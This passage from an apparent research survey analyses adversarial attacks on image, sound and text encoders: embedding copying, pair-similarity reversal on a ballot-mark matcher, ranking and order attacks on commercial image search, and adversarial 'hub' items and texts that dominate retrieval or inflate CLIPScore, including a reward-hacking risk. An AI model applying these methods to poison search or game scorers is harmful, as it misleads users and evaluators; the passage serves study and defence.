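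Attacking attention mattered more for tasks that depend on detail within the image. Silva and colleagues also attacked DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, in a system that divides a picture into labelled regions. The system's score, which measures how well its regions overlap with the correct ones, fell from 0.420 to 0.026 under the embedding attack and to 0.008 under the attention attack. An attack can evidently ruin much of what an encoder represents about an image even when another attack would move the overall embedding more effectively.

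The search results show that the images moved relative to the fixed captions, but not how much the neighbour lists among the images changed. The attack also transferred poorly. When Silva and colleagues built perturbations on a CLIP model with a transformer network and tested them on a CLIP model with a convolutional one, the success rate for the top ten captions was 0.93%. It was 0.10% for two other image-text models, ALBEF and TCL.

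### Copying another input's neighbours

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) moves an image's embedding toward a specific target, rather than just away from where it started. The embedding is the image's activations at a chosen layer of an image classifier. Sabour and colleagues took a source image and an unrelated guide image, then searched for a change to the source that brought its embedding as close as possible to the guide's. They limited the change to 10 brightness levels out of 255 for any pixel, and saw little or no trace of the guide in the altered images.

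In 100 random pairs on the CaffeNet classifier, the altered source received the guide's label 95 times and never kept its own, even though the loss contained no labels. On five other networks, the guide's label appeared in 97% to 100% of cases.

The distances show that the attack moved images towards their guides, not just across the boundary between two classes. Sabour and colleagues tested more than 20,000 pairs using one of CaffeNet's last layers. Even when each pixel could change by at most 5 brightness levels, the attack cut the distance to the guide by at least a fifth in 99.9% of pairs. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, closer than any other image of the guide's class.

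For each of six networks, they then took 100 pairs, found the three nearest neighbours of the altered image (excluding the guide itself), and counted how many were also among the guide's three nearest neighbours. All three matched in 71% of pairs for CaffeNet and in up to 91% for the other networks. At least two matched in 95% to 100% of pairs. For CaffeNet, the mean overlap with the guide's list is therefore between 0.87 and 0.89.

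This overlap differs from the usual measure of damage, which compares an image's neighbours before and after an attack. But the source and guide belonged to different classes, so their original neighbour lists probably had little in common. An image that gained nearly all of the guide's neighbours therefore probably lost nearly all of its own.

An altered image could still be detectable if its embedding were in an unusual position among its new neighbours. To check this, Sabour and colleagues compared the directions from the altered image to 15 of the guide's neighbours with the directions from the guide to the same 15, and averaged the cosines of the angles between them. From a natural image far outside the group, the directions to its members would span a narrower range. They also fitted a Gaussian model to the area around the guide and measured how likely each altered image was under it.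 On both measures the altered images resembled nearby natural ones, which makes them harder to detect by looking for embeddings in unusual positions.

However, the new neighbourhood is specific to the network under attack. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually didn't assign them the guide's label. An attacker without access to the encoder might therefore be able to move an image away from its original neighbours, but would have much less control over its new ones.

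### Reversing the similarity of pairs

The Relational Geometry Attack of Zhao and colleagues targets the relation between two images rather than single images. It is aimed mainly at MarkMatch, the system for comparing marks on ballots, which turns each 51 × 51 pixel image into a vector of 64 numbers. The logit of a pair, written ℓ, is its cosine similarity divided by 0.07. MarkMatch accepts a pair when the match probability exceeds about 0.9962, which corresponds to a logit of about 5.57 or a cosine similarity of 0.39.

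The loss measures how the attack changes each logit:

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢ (ℓᵢ after − ℓᵢ before),

where α is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other pair, and Zhao and colleagues set every weight w to 1. Minimising the loss pushes matching pairs apart and pulls the others together. An extra term adds a penalty if the average logit in a batch moves the wrong way for either group.

The generator, the network that produces the perturbations, is a U-Net, which compresses an image and then expands it again, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. It receives one image at a time, without the other mark that the system will compare it with. The attack limits the change to each pixel value to 16/255, then scales the whole perturbation down to an L2 length of at most 2.5. The pixel limit alone would allow a length of about 5.5 for images of this size. Removing the L2 limit made the colour changes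 more visible but hardly made the attack stronger.

Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on 1,578 labelled pairs, without changing the victim model, and tested it on 394 others. They call the test stage black-box because the attacker only submits images. But the generator was trained using the victim's gradients, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar model. They also compared the generator with an attack built on a substitute model, which is closer to that situation and did much less damage.

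| Attack on MarkMatch | Accuracy | Mean logit, matching pairs | Mean logit, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 9.99 | 0.64 |
| Repeated queries only | 91.9% | 9.90 | 1.75 |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 73.6% | 6.24 | 1.47 |
| Diff-PGD, with the victim's gradients | 66.0% | 5.15 | 1.26 |
| Relational Geometry Attack | 38.6% | −2.48 | 3.34 |

The average cosine similarity between two marks by the same person fell from 0.70 to −0.17, while the average between two marks by different people rose from 0.04 to 0.23. On average, marks by different people became more similar than marks by the same person.

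The reversal is incomplete. MarkMatch would still correctly reject a typical non-matching pair, because the mean logit of these pairs, 3.34, is well below the acceptance threshold of 5.57. About half of the pairs match, so rejecting every pair would give an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy fell to 38.6%, so the attack must have made MarkMatch accept at least 23% of the non-matching pairs. A cheat who wants one person's marks to pass as several people's only needs MarkMatch to reject matching pairs, which seems to be easier than making two people's marks look like one person's.

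Zhao and colleagues also attacked three signature-verification systems. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 32.4% on SigScatNet, from 100% to 50.0% on SigNet and from 97.0% to 50.1% on a DenseNet model. If those tests are balanced too, the last two results are about what a system would score by giving every pair the same answer.

The generator's large lead over Diff-PGD, which also uses a diffusion model to guide its samples, probably reflects how Zhao and colleagues set up Diff-PGD rather than a general weakness of step-by-step attacks. An attack that optimises each pair separately, with the same loss and budget, could start from the generator's output and do at least as well. The generator's clear advantage is speed, since it needs no optimisation queries after training, whereas the attack by repeated queries needed 428 per pair.

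Zhao and colleagues say their attack corrupts the "manifold", the overall shape that the embeddings form, and its global organisation. But they measured only accuracy and average logits over a list of pairs. The 394 test pairs contain at most 788 images, which could form 310,078 pairs, so the test may have covered as little as 0.13% of the distances. They didn't compute neighbour lists, ranks or in-degrees. The neighbour lists very probably changed a lot, given how far the matching pairs moved apart. But the same averages could arise if the marks scattered, formed new groups or crowded around a few hubs, each of which would affect a search or clustering system differently.

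They also altered both images in every pair and did not test altered marks against clean ones, so it isn't clear how well a single altered mark would escape detection in an unaltered collection. In a separate experiment, randomly transforming the images before comparison raised accuracy under attack from 36.3% to 48.0%, so the attack depends partly on the exact pixel pattern.

### Raising and lowering ranks

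An image's rank in search results depends on how close it is to the query compared with other images, so the attacks in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) include those other images in the loss. The candidate attack alters a stored image to raise or lower its rank for chosen queries. The query attack alters the query to raise or lower the ranks of chosen stored images.

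Suppose a candidate is at distance 0.9 from the query and three rivals are at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. The loss for raising the candidate subtracts each rival's distance from the candidate's and counts negative results as zero, which gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. The third rival adds nothing because the candidate already ranks above it, so the gradient comes only from the two rivals closer to the query. The loss for lowering the candidate reverses each subtraction. For several queries, the attacker adds up their losses.

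Zhou and colleagues tested the attacks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 photographs from eBay. They gave ranks as percentages of the full list, with 0% at the top. These are the average ranks for the product photographs when no pixel value changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

| Attack | Before | After, one target | After, ten targets at once |
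|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a candidate to raise it | 50% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Alter a candidate to lower it | 1.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Alter a query to raise candidates | 50% | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| Alter a query to lower candidates | 0.5% | 54.9% | 21.9% |

A candidate attack alters a candidate to change its rank for chosen queries, while a query attack alters a query to change the ranks of chosen candidates. Lowering a candidate for ten queries was almost as easy as for one, probably because Zhou and colleagues chose those queries from the ones closest to the candidate, so moving it away from one moved it away from all of them. To raise a candidate, they chose queries at random, so the image had to move closer to ten unrelated queries at once.

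The query attacks look weaker partly because Zhou and colleagues made them harder. An altered photograph of a lamp that returns shelves and toasters would attract attention, so they added a penalty for pushing down five other items near the top of the original results. On the digits, a query attack without the penalty moved the chosen candidate from 50% to 0.2% of the way down the ranking, but those five items fell to an average of 33.6%. With a moderate penalty, the candidate reached only 6.3% and the five items stayed within the top 3.6%. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version that also develops defences, the weight of this penalty grows exponentially as the protected items fall in the ranking.

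A large change in rank doesn't necessarily put an item on a short neighbour list. The strongest candidate attack on the digits raised an image to an average rank of 2.1%, or about 210th among 10,000 test images. Even the 0.0% for the product photographs is rounded, so the average rank could be anywhere up to 30 in a list of about 60,000 images. Some of these candidates must have entered the top ten, but an average rank can't show how many.

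Zhou and colleagues also found a single perturbation that worked on many digits. When they added it to images they hadn't used to design it, the average candidate rose from 50% to 18.5% of the way down the ranking. Their loss compares each altered candidate with queries and rivals that stay in place, so this result is consistent with the fact that a shared shift leaves a Euclidean graph unchanged. If the perturbation moved all embeddings by roughly the same vector, adding it to every image at once would have little effect on Euclidean distances.

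The attacks transferred moderately well between models. Candidates altered using a small convolutional network rose from 50% to 31.3% in the ranking of a larger network, ResNet-18, where 0% is the top. An attack designed on ResNet-18 itself raised them to 2.2%.

### Rearranging the top results

An attacker may also care about the order of the top few results, since shoppers click more on the first products they see. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Order Attack, which alters a query image so that chosen candidates appear in a chosen order. The loss adds a penalty for each pair of candidates in the wrong order (five candidates make ten pairs). A second term keeps the candidates near the top of the results.

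Some rankings of candidates are impossible for any query. For example, if three candidates lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, no query can rank them in the order −1, 1, 0. The query would have to be left of 0 to be closer to −1 than to 1, but right of 0.5 to be closer to 1 than to 0. Moving the query off the line doesn't help, because that adds the same amount to all three squared distances.

In higher dimensions this obstacle mostly disappears. For a query at q, the squared distances to candidates at cᵢ and cⱼ differ by

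‖cᵢ‖² − ‖cⱼ‖² − 2q · (cᵢ − cⱼ).

Comparing the first candidate with each of the others gives k − 1 such differences. If the k candidates extend in k − 1 independent directions, a suitable q can give these differences any values, so every order of the candidates occurs somewhere in the space. Five candidates need only four dimensions, and with hundreds available, the harder problem is to reach the right position with a small change to the image and without moving far from the candidates.

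Zhou and colleagues measured how well their attack reordered the candidates by Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the requested order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect result and averages 0 for a random one. For the top five product photographs, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, the attack achieved a correlation of 0.448, and the candidates' average rank went from 2.0 to 4.9 (counting the top result as rank 0). Without the term that keeps the candidates near the top, the correlation reached 0.932, but the average rank worsened to about 970.

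Longer lists were harder to control. With the largest budget, 16/255, the correlation was 0.481 for five product photographs and 0.200 for 25. For clothing pictures, the figures were 0.599 and 0.149. Each figure is an average over 10,000 attacks with random target orders.

A commercial service doesn't reveal its gradients and usually returns only the top of the ranking. For this case, Zhou and colleagues replaced the loss with a score computed from the returned list alone. Each pair of candidates scores 1 if it is in the requested order and −1 if it isn't or if either candidate is missing. An optimiser then submits slightly different images to estimate which changes raise the average score.

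They tried this on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer, which returns 50 products. After 200 queries, they had altered a clothing photograph so that its top five products appeared in the order they wanted, without changing any pixel value by more than 1/255.

| Product | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7132 | 0.6960 |
| B | 0.6336 | 0.5724 |
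| C | 0.6079 | 0.5763 |
| D | 0.5726 | 0.5827 |
| E | 0.5700 | 0.5898 |

The new order is A, E, D, C, B. Zhou and colleagues report that the item in seventh place after the attack had a similarity of 0.5728, slightly above B's, so B must have dropped out of the top five. Neighbourhood overlap at k = 5 is therefore below 1; it would have stayed at 1 if the attack had only reordered the five nearest neighbours.

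This example was also one of the better outcomes. Because JD allowed each user only 500 queries a day, Zhou and colleagues limited their larger test to 100 queries per attack. The average score was 0.187 over 200 attacks on the top ten products, so about 59% of pairs ended in the requested order, against 50% by chance. The average fell to 0.039 for the top 25. On Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, using changes of up to 8/255, the average was 0.452 for five results, 0.152 for ten and almost zero for 25.

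A larger perturbation budget didn't help on JD. At 4/255 most of the chosen products disappeared from the 50 results, and at 16/255 nearly all of them did. Reordering the top results requires small, precise movements, and a larger perturbation easily replaces the whole neighbourhood. The attack also failed where many products had identical similarity scores, as happened with a machine learning textbook.

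### Targeting a whole neighbour list

The last loss in the table covers all of an input's neighbours at once. A hard list, on which each item either appears or doesn't, gives no useful gradient. A softened list instead gives every stored item xⱼ a weight

pⱼ = exp(−d(x, xⱼ)²/T) / Σₗ exp(−d(x, xₗ)²/T).

The weights add up to one, and the closest items get the most. A smaller T concentrates the weight on the very nearest. If p and p′ are the weights before and after the attack, the attacker can try to increase

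Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/p′ⱼ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. It is zero if the weights stay the same, and it becomes large if the old neighbours lose most of their weight.

Suppose x has one neighbour at a distance of 1 to its left and another at √2 to its right. With T = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Moving x 0.3 to the right changes the weights to 0.39 and 0.61, which reverses their order, and the divergence is 0.24. Moving x by 10 at right angles to the line adds 100 to both squared distances. This cancels out of the formula, so the weights don't change and the divergence is zero. An attacker who only maximised displacement would choose the second move.

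The gradient of this loss with respect to the j-th squared distance is (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)/T, which is zero for the unaltered input, so the attack has to start with a small random change. Each step also requires the distance to every stored item, or about N²/2 distances if the attack alters all N items in a collection. Restricting each list to a few hundred nearby items would avoid most of this computation, but the attacker would then miss more distant items that become neighbours.

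The attacks of Silva, Sabour, Zhao, Zhou and their colleagues all use simpler losses. Sabour and colleagues come closest because they counted shared neighbours, although the guide is the only other item in their loss. Their results also suggest that an attacker with full access to the encoder may not need the softened list to replace one input's neighbours, since copying the embedding of any distant item also gives the input that item's neighbours. The softened list would be more useful for altering many inputs together, because copying gives no rule for choosing the guides that would most damage the graph.

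The same weights can also describe in-degree. If they are arranged in a matrix whose row i is the softened neighbour list of item i, the sum of column j measures how prominently item j features in the other items' lists. This sum averages about one over the collection. An attacker can disrupt many lists by changing the rows, or turn a single item into a hub by raising its column sum.

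## Experiments that make one item the neighbour of thousands of queries

Zhang and colleagues turn an ordinary image or sound into a hub by moving its embedding towards the mean of a sample of queries, without calculating neighbour lists. Theory already suggests that a point at the centre of the queries would be a near neighbour of many of them. The experiments test whether a small change to a real input can bring its embedding close enough to the centre to have this effect.

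### Building a hub from 100 queries

The attacker first collects queries that resemble the ones users will send. The encoder turns them into embeddings, and the attacker scales each one to length one and takes their mean, c. The attacker then picks any image or sound to promote, such as an advertisement, and uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation δ that minimises

−cos(f(x + δ), c).

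Zhang and colleagues normally used 100 queries and 1,000 steps, and limited changes to 16/255 per pixel value for images and 0.05 per sample for sound. The loss contains only one target, so a step takes no more computation with 10,000 queries than with 100. The attacker also doesn't need to know what else is in the collection.

The experiments covered three kinds of search. The first used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, with five captions for each photograph. The second used captions to search 816 sound clips from AudioCaps. The third used 5,724 bird photographs from CUB-200-2011 to search 200 others, one from each class in the dataset.

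Zhang and colleagues tested four encoders. ImageBind handles six kinds of input and AudioCLIP handles three. The other two are open versions of CLIP, one with a transformer (OpenCLIP-ViT) and one with a convolutional network (OpenCLIP-RN50). In each test, the researchers made 100 hubs from randomly chosen items, added them to the collection one at a time, and averaged the results. They counted how many queries returned the hub, so the experiments measure how often it appears in the neighbour lists of queries, not in those of other stored items.

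### One image against 25,000 captions

On MS COCO, a single altered photograph became the top result for most captions with every encoder.

| Encoder | Hub is the top result | Correct image is the top result, before and after | Correct image is in the top ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 48.4%, 10.9% | 81.0%, 79.8% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 48.5%, 11.3% | 81.1%, 79.9% |
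| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 28.3%, 1.4% | 64.1%, 62.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 18.8%, 8.8% | 50.7%, 49.3% |

Recall@1 for the correct images fell sharply while their Recall@10 hardly changed, because the hub takes only one place in each list. A correct image that drops from first to second no longer counts towards Recall@1, but Recall@10 loses only those that were tenth. With ImageBind, Recall@10 fell from 81.0% to 79.8%, so the correct image had been tenth for about 1.2% of the captions. Someone who looks through ten results would usually still find the right photograph, but a program that uses only the top result would now fail on most queries.

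Correct matches were somewhat harder to displace than wrong ones. With ImageBind, the hub failed to rank first for 14.9% of the captions. The correct image ranked first for 10.9% of the captions and a wrong image for the other 4.0%. So the hub failed to displace about 23% of the correct images that had originally ranked first, compared with about 8% of the wrong images that had.

With ImageBind, the adversarial hub came first for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub, which arose without an attacker, came first for 102, so the adversarial hub was about 200 times as popular. The natural hub was in turn about 20 times as popular as the average photograph, which comes first for five captions because there are five times as many captions as photographs.

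Success levelled off at around 100 sampled queries, or 0.4% of the captions in the test. A larger perturbation also helped little. With ImageBind, raising the pixel limit from 16/255 to 64/255 increased the share of captions for which the hub came first only to 91.5%, while halving the limit to 8/255 reduced the share to 62.8%.

Sound clips were somewhat harder to turn into hubs. An altered clip was the top result for 52.2% of the AudioCaps captions with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP. Even before the attack, these encoders ranked the correct clip first for only 10.6% and 6.2% of the captions, respectively.

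### The modality gap

The hub can outrank the correct image because captions and images occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that the gap comes mainly from contrastive training itself, not from mismatched data or too little training.

Zhang and colleagues measured the separation between images and captions in ImageBind. The average cosine similarity was 0.219 between a random caption and the other captions, 0.292 between a random image and the other images, and only 0.014 between a random image and the captions. An image and its own caption averaged 0.311, while the mean of all the captions had an average similarity of 0.454 to the individual captions. An altered image reached an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions, so it was closer to them than a typical image is to its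 own caption.

The attack turned the image's embedding most of the way towards the captions, although it changed no pixel value by more than 16/255. As in Li and colleagues' analysis of cosine distance, a vector's average similarity to the captions is s times its cosine with their centre, where s is the length of the mean of the unit caption embeddings. At the centre the cosine is 1, so s equals the centre's average similarity, 0.454. The hub's average of 0.392 then gives a cosine of about 0.86, which puts it about 30° from the centre. A random image averages 0.014, which puts it at about 88°. Any embedding within about 47° of the centre would have an average similarity at least as high as the true pairs' 0.311.

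By the same calculation, an attack that copies a typical caption should do worse. Such a caption has a cosine of 0.454 with the centre, so its average similarity to the captions is about 0.454², or 0.21, well below 0.311. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the mean with the medoid, the most central of the actual sample queries, the hub's Recall@1 fell from 85.1% to 11.8%. The geometric median, which doesn't have to coincide with any query, worked as well as the mean (85.3%). This agrees with the theory of natural hubs, in which even the most central data points are far from the centre.

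When the queries were also images, the hub rarely came first.

| Encoder | Correct class first before the attack | Hub first | Hub in the top five | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 59.5% | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 44.8% | 66.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a hub only has to be closer to the query than the other stored items are, and those items are much closer when they share the query's modality. The centre of the images should be a strong hub, with an average similarity to the images of about √0.292, or 0.54. But a photograph of a bird probably has a few stored photographs of similar birds that are closer to it than the hub is. The hub ranks below those few and above nearly everything else, which fits its median rank between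 4 and 5 on the two stronger encoders.

The top-ten figures may not hold in a larger collection. Ten results make up about 5% of this one, and in a larger one more photographs could lie closer to each query than the adversarial hub does. The hub's lead over natural hubs was also smaller here. With OpenCLIP-ViT, it came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. Some of the natural hub's first places were correct, since each stored photograph is a correct answer to about 28 queries, whereas the adversarial hub is always wrong.

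Zhang and colleagues offer the modality gap as a conjectured explanation. They didn't vary the gap with the encoder and data held fixed, and their text and image searches differ in subject and size as well as in the kind of query. A different attack gives the conjecture some independent support. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) adds a short optimised fragment to a fixed malicious text so that image queries retrieve it from among 25,000 MS COCO captions. Two optimised tokens (a token is a word or part of one) put the text in the top five for 40% of the target images, and five tokens achieved perfect retrieval. The paper also attributes this success mainly to the low similarity between images and their correct captions.

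Closing the gap is a possible remedy, but it can create new hubs. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) corrects the gap in CLIP and then uses the encoder to classify images, with no attacker involved. In the worst setting of a linear correction, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong. On average, the five most common wrong classes accounted for 67.2% of these new errors.

### Hubs for one topic

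A hub that appears for every search is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for particular topics. The method is the same except that the attacker averages only queries about the topic. In one version, they chose 100 words for visible things in the MS COCO captions and, for each word, averaged every caption that contained it. In the other, they used k-means to divide the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters and treated each cluster as a topic, so a cluster of outdoor adventures could include both "mountain climbing" and "camping".

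| Hub on ImageBind | First for its own topic | In the top ten for its own topic | First for unrelated captions | In the top ten for unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The mean of a cluster of captions is a much better target than the mean of captions that share a word. Clustering groups captions that are close together, whereas captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their mean isn't especially close to any of them.

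The cluster hubs are less selective than they appear from the percentages. An average cluster contains 25 captions, while 8.6% of the remaining captions is about 2,150. A typical cluster hub therefore came first for roughly 85 times as many unrelated captions as related ones. A word hub came first for only about 50 unrelated captions. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is puzzling because captions that share a word are more varied than captions in a cluster. Their mean should therefore lie nearer the overall centre and attract more unrelated captions.

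The topic hubs started as random photographs, so they can't have worked just because the original pictures already showed the topic. However, they seem to have been tested on the same captions that were averaged to make them, so the 100% figure is weaker evidence than the result for universal hubs, which were made from 100 captions and succeeded on thousands of others. Topic hubs still matter for defence, because most of them got past query bank normalisation, which kept universal hubs out of first place.

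### Attacking an unfamiliar encoder

In all these experiments, the attacker has the encoder's parameters. To study attacks without this access, Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three of their four encoders at once and tested them on the fourth.

| Encoder left out | Hub is the top result | Median rank of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 597 |
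| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 764 |

The two successes are effectively one case, because ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT and adds other kinds of input, so an attacker who has one model already has most of the other. The topic hubs followed the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues built them on ImageBind and tested them on OpenCLIP, word hubs ranked first for 26.1% of the captions on their topic and cluster hubs for 100%. Transfer between other pairs of encoders was much weaker.

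Even in the two failures, the attack moved the hub towards the captions on the unfamiliar encoders, since a random photograph would have a median rank of about 2,500. But it did not move the hub far enough to beat the best of 5,000 photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to do better, because a few encoders dominate real systems and an attacker can often guess which one a system uses. This would make the attack a serious threat to systems built on popular public encoders, but the experiment gives little reason to expect success against a company that trained its own.

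An attacker with no similar encoder can instead improve the image by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a random-search method, to raise the image's similarity to the mean of the sample queries. The attacker needs a service that returns embeddings, not just search results. After up to 100,000 requests per hub, the hub came first for 0.7% of captions on ImageBind and 5.0% on OpenCLIP-RN50, and reached the top ten for 15.2% and 23.4%. The top-ten figure for ImageBind varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points, larger than its mean. On AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, this slow method worked much better than transfer.

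Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application by Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses its own version of CLIP, so they built the hubs with OpenCLIP-ViT and uploaded them to a collection of the same bird photographs. A hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%, compared with about 0.5% and 2.5% for a random item.

They describe this as comparable to their tests with full access to the encoder, but it is comparable only in how often the hub ranked first. With full access to OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub reached the top five for 61.0% of queries. The Pinecone encoder was also less accurate before the attack, ranking the correct class first for 25.4% of queries compared with 59.5%, which probably made it easier for the hub to rank first. The application comes from a Pinecone tutorial, so the test shows that a hub can still work when moved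 to a commercial database and a somewhat different encoder, but not what would happen in a customer's much larger collection.

### Guessing what users will ask

An attacker may not know what users search for either. Zhang and colleagues therefore made hubs from texts in other datasets and tested them on MS COCO captions. The table shows how often the hub came first for the captions it targeted.

| Source of the attacker's queries | Universal hub | Word hub | Cluster hub |
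|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT (descriptions of videos) | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps (descriptions of sounds) | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 (bird texts) | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

The effectiveness of a universal hub depends heavily on what the substitute queries describe. Descriptions of videos mention many of the same objects and scenes as MS COCO captions, so their mean embedding is probably close to that of the captions, while the mean embedding of texts about birds is not.

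The comparison favours the topic hubs, which appear almost unaffected by this problem. Zhang and colleagues clustered the substitute texts together with the real MS COCO captions, then averaged only the substitute texts in each cluster. An attacker who didn't know the real captions couldn't form the clusters this way. The result for bird texts may also come from a single cluster, since its standard deviation is zero.

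The success of word hubs depends heavily on the choice of words. Hubs made from descriptions of videos ranked first for 67.1% of their target captions, compared with 28.6% for the earlier hubs made from MS COCO's own captions. The video descriptions give worse information about the queries, so they can't explain the better result. But the new test used words that appear in both datasets instead of the original list of 100, and success varied between words with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points.

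### Hub texts

Texts are harder to turn into hubs than images or sounds because gradient descent can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel. The idea for creating such texts came from natural hubs, according to the slides of a talk, *260624_NLP-colloquium* (Deguchi, 2026). While building a vector database to search the training text of language models, Deguchi was troubled by entries that kept appearing near the top whatever the query.

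In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) attacked COMET, a program that scores translations. They found one text that received high scores as a translation of many different sentences. They then improved the method and applied it to CLIP in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026). The method works backwards from an embedding to a text in three steps.

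1. Find the best embedding. As with the captions above, average cosine similarity is highest in the direction of the mean. Deguchi and colleagues calculated this mean, m, from the embeddings of 5,000 MS COCO images, each scaled to length one.
2. Turn it into words. They trained a second network to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, gave it m, and had it write 4,096 candidate texts. They kept the candidate with the highest average similarity to the images.
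3. Improve the words. A search picks a random position in the text, tries every token in the vocabulary there, and keeps the best few versions. It repeats this until no single replacement helps.

The last step is necessary because there may be no text whose embedding is exactly m. For the smallest CLIP model in the study, ViT-B/32, the search made 382 replacements in a text of 23 tokens and took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors. The search needs only the embedding of each text it tries, not gradients. An attacker would still need very many embeddings, which could be impractical to get from a service that limits requests.

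The resulting text begins "today color photo" and continues with fragments such as "dishstaged" and "garethapproached". Hub texts for two other CLIP models also contain "photo" or "photographer". Deguchi and colleagues suggest that such words were common in the training captions, so the training data may have contributed to these hubs.

In a plot of the embeddings, the hub text leaves the region of the captions during the search and moves towards the centre of the images. This is what the modality-gap explanation would predict, and it mirrors the image hubs of Zhang and colleagues, which moved towards the centre of the captions. But the plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into three, so it can't show how close the text came to the centre of the images.

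### Fooling an automatic judge of captions

Researchers use CLIP to grade captions as well as to find them. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between an image and a caption by 2.5 and counts negative values as zero. It doesn't compare the caption with one written by a person, so the score includes no check that the caption makes sense.

Deguchi and colleagues used the same hub text as the caption for every image in the MS COCO test set. With ViT-B/32, the hub text's average score was 0.842, compared with 0.759 for human-written captions of the individual images, and it scored higher than the human caption on 78.6% of the images. These averages correspond to cosine similarities of 0.337 and 0.304. The human captions' average similarity is close to the 0.311 that Zhang and colleagues found for true pairs in ImageBind, so here too a hub needs only a low cosine similarity to outscore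 a typical true match.

The hub texts beat the human average on MS COCO for all ten CLIP-type encoders, but for only five on nocaps, whose images differ from those used to make the texts. The largest drop was for DFN5B-CLIP-ViT-H-14-378, whose hub text beat 90.0% of the human captions on MS COCO but only 41.1% on nocaps. Part of that text's advantage evidently came from fitting the MS COCO images. Even so, the score is hard to trust when a meaningless text beats two in five human captions.

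According to Deguchi, this encoder also agrees best of the ten with human judgements of captions, so agreement on ordinary captions didn't protect it against an abnormal one. He also warns that if developers use such a score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a model could learn to produce the hub text. In translation, simply comparing a text's words with a reference translation would catch many hub texts, but no equivalent comparison exists between a text and an image.

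### Hub texts in search results

To test search, Deguchi and colleagues added the hub text to the captions searched with image queries, first once and then 1,000 times. These are the results on MS COCO for four encoders, including SigLIP-2, which uses a different training loss from CLIP.

| Encoder | Correct caption first, before and after one copy | Correct captions in the top 1,000, before and after 1,000 copies |
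|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5%, 44.2% | 99.0%, 52.2% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9%, 50.4% | 99.5%, 49.3% |
| SigLIP-2 | 69.4%, 54.2% | 99.8%, 37.7% |
| DFN5B-CLIP-ViT-H-14-378 | 70.4%, 41.1% | 99.7%, 24.2% |

With ViT-B/32, adding a randomly chosen caption once made no difference, and adding it 1,000 times reduced the share of correct captions in the top 1,000 only from 99.0% to 98.6%. The damage therefore comes from the hub text's position, not just from the extra entries. The two encoders that were most accurate before the attack lost the most accuracy.

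The copies all have the same embedding, so they appear in the ranking as one block. A correct caption below the block can't be in the top 1,000, while one above it keeps its rank. The last column therefore also shows how many correct captions were more similar to the image than the hub text was. With ViT-B/32, the hub text was more similar to the image than about 48% of correct captions were, compared with 78.6% in the scoring test. Deguchi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

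A single hub text displaced far fewer correct results than a single hub image did. With ViT-B/32, the hub text removed the correct caption from first place for 6.3% of the images, while the hub image on ImageBind did the same to the correct image for 37.5% of the captions. The encoders and search directions differ, but the hub text probably did worse for two other reasons. Each image query has five correct captions, and the hub text has to beat the best of them. Texts also can't reach every point in the embedding space, whereas an attacker can adjust an image's pixels almost continuously.

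Hub texts are also easier to recognise than altered photographs, because anyone who reads one can see that it is nonsense, while an altered photograph still looks like the original advertisement or product. A language model could flag the nonsense too, but Deguchi and colleagues warn that running such a filter on every entry would take a lot of computation and might also remove harmless texts full of technical terms or new words.

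## Experiments that plant entries in a vector database

A single hub has to attract every query, but an attacker who can add many entries can divide the queries or the stored data into groups and aim a few entries at each group. How accurately the attacker can aim depends on what the database accepts.

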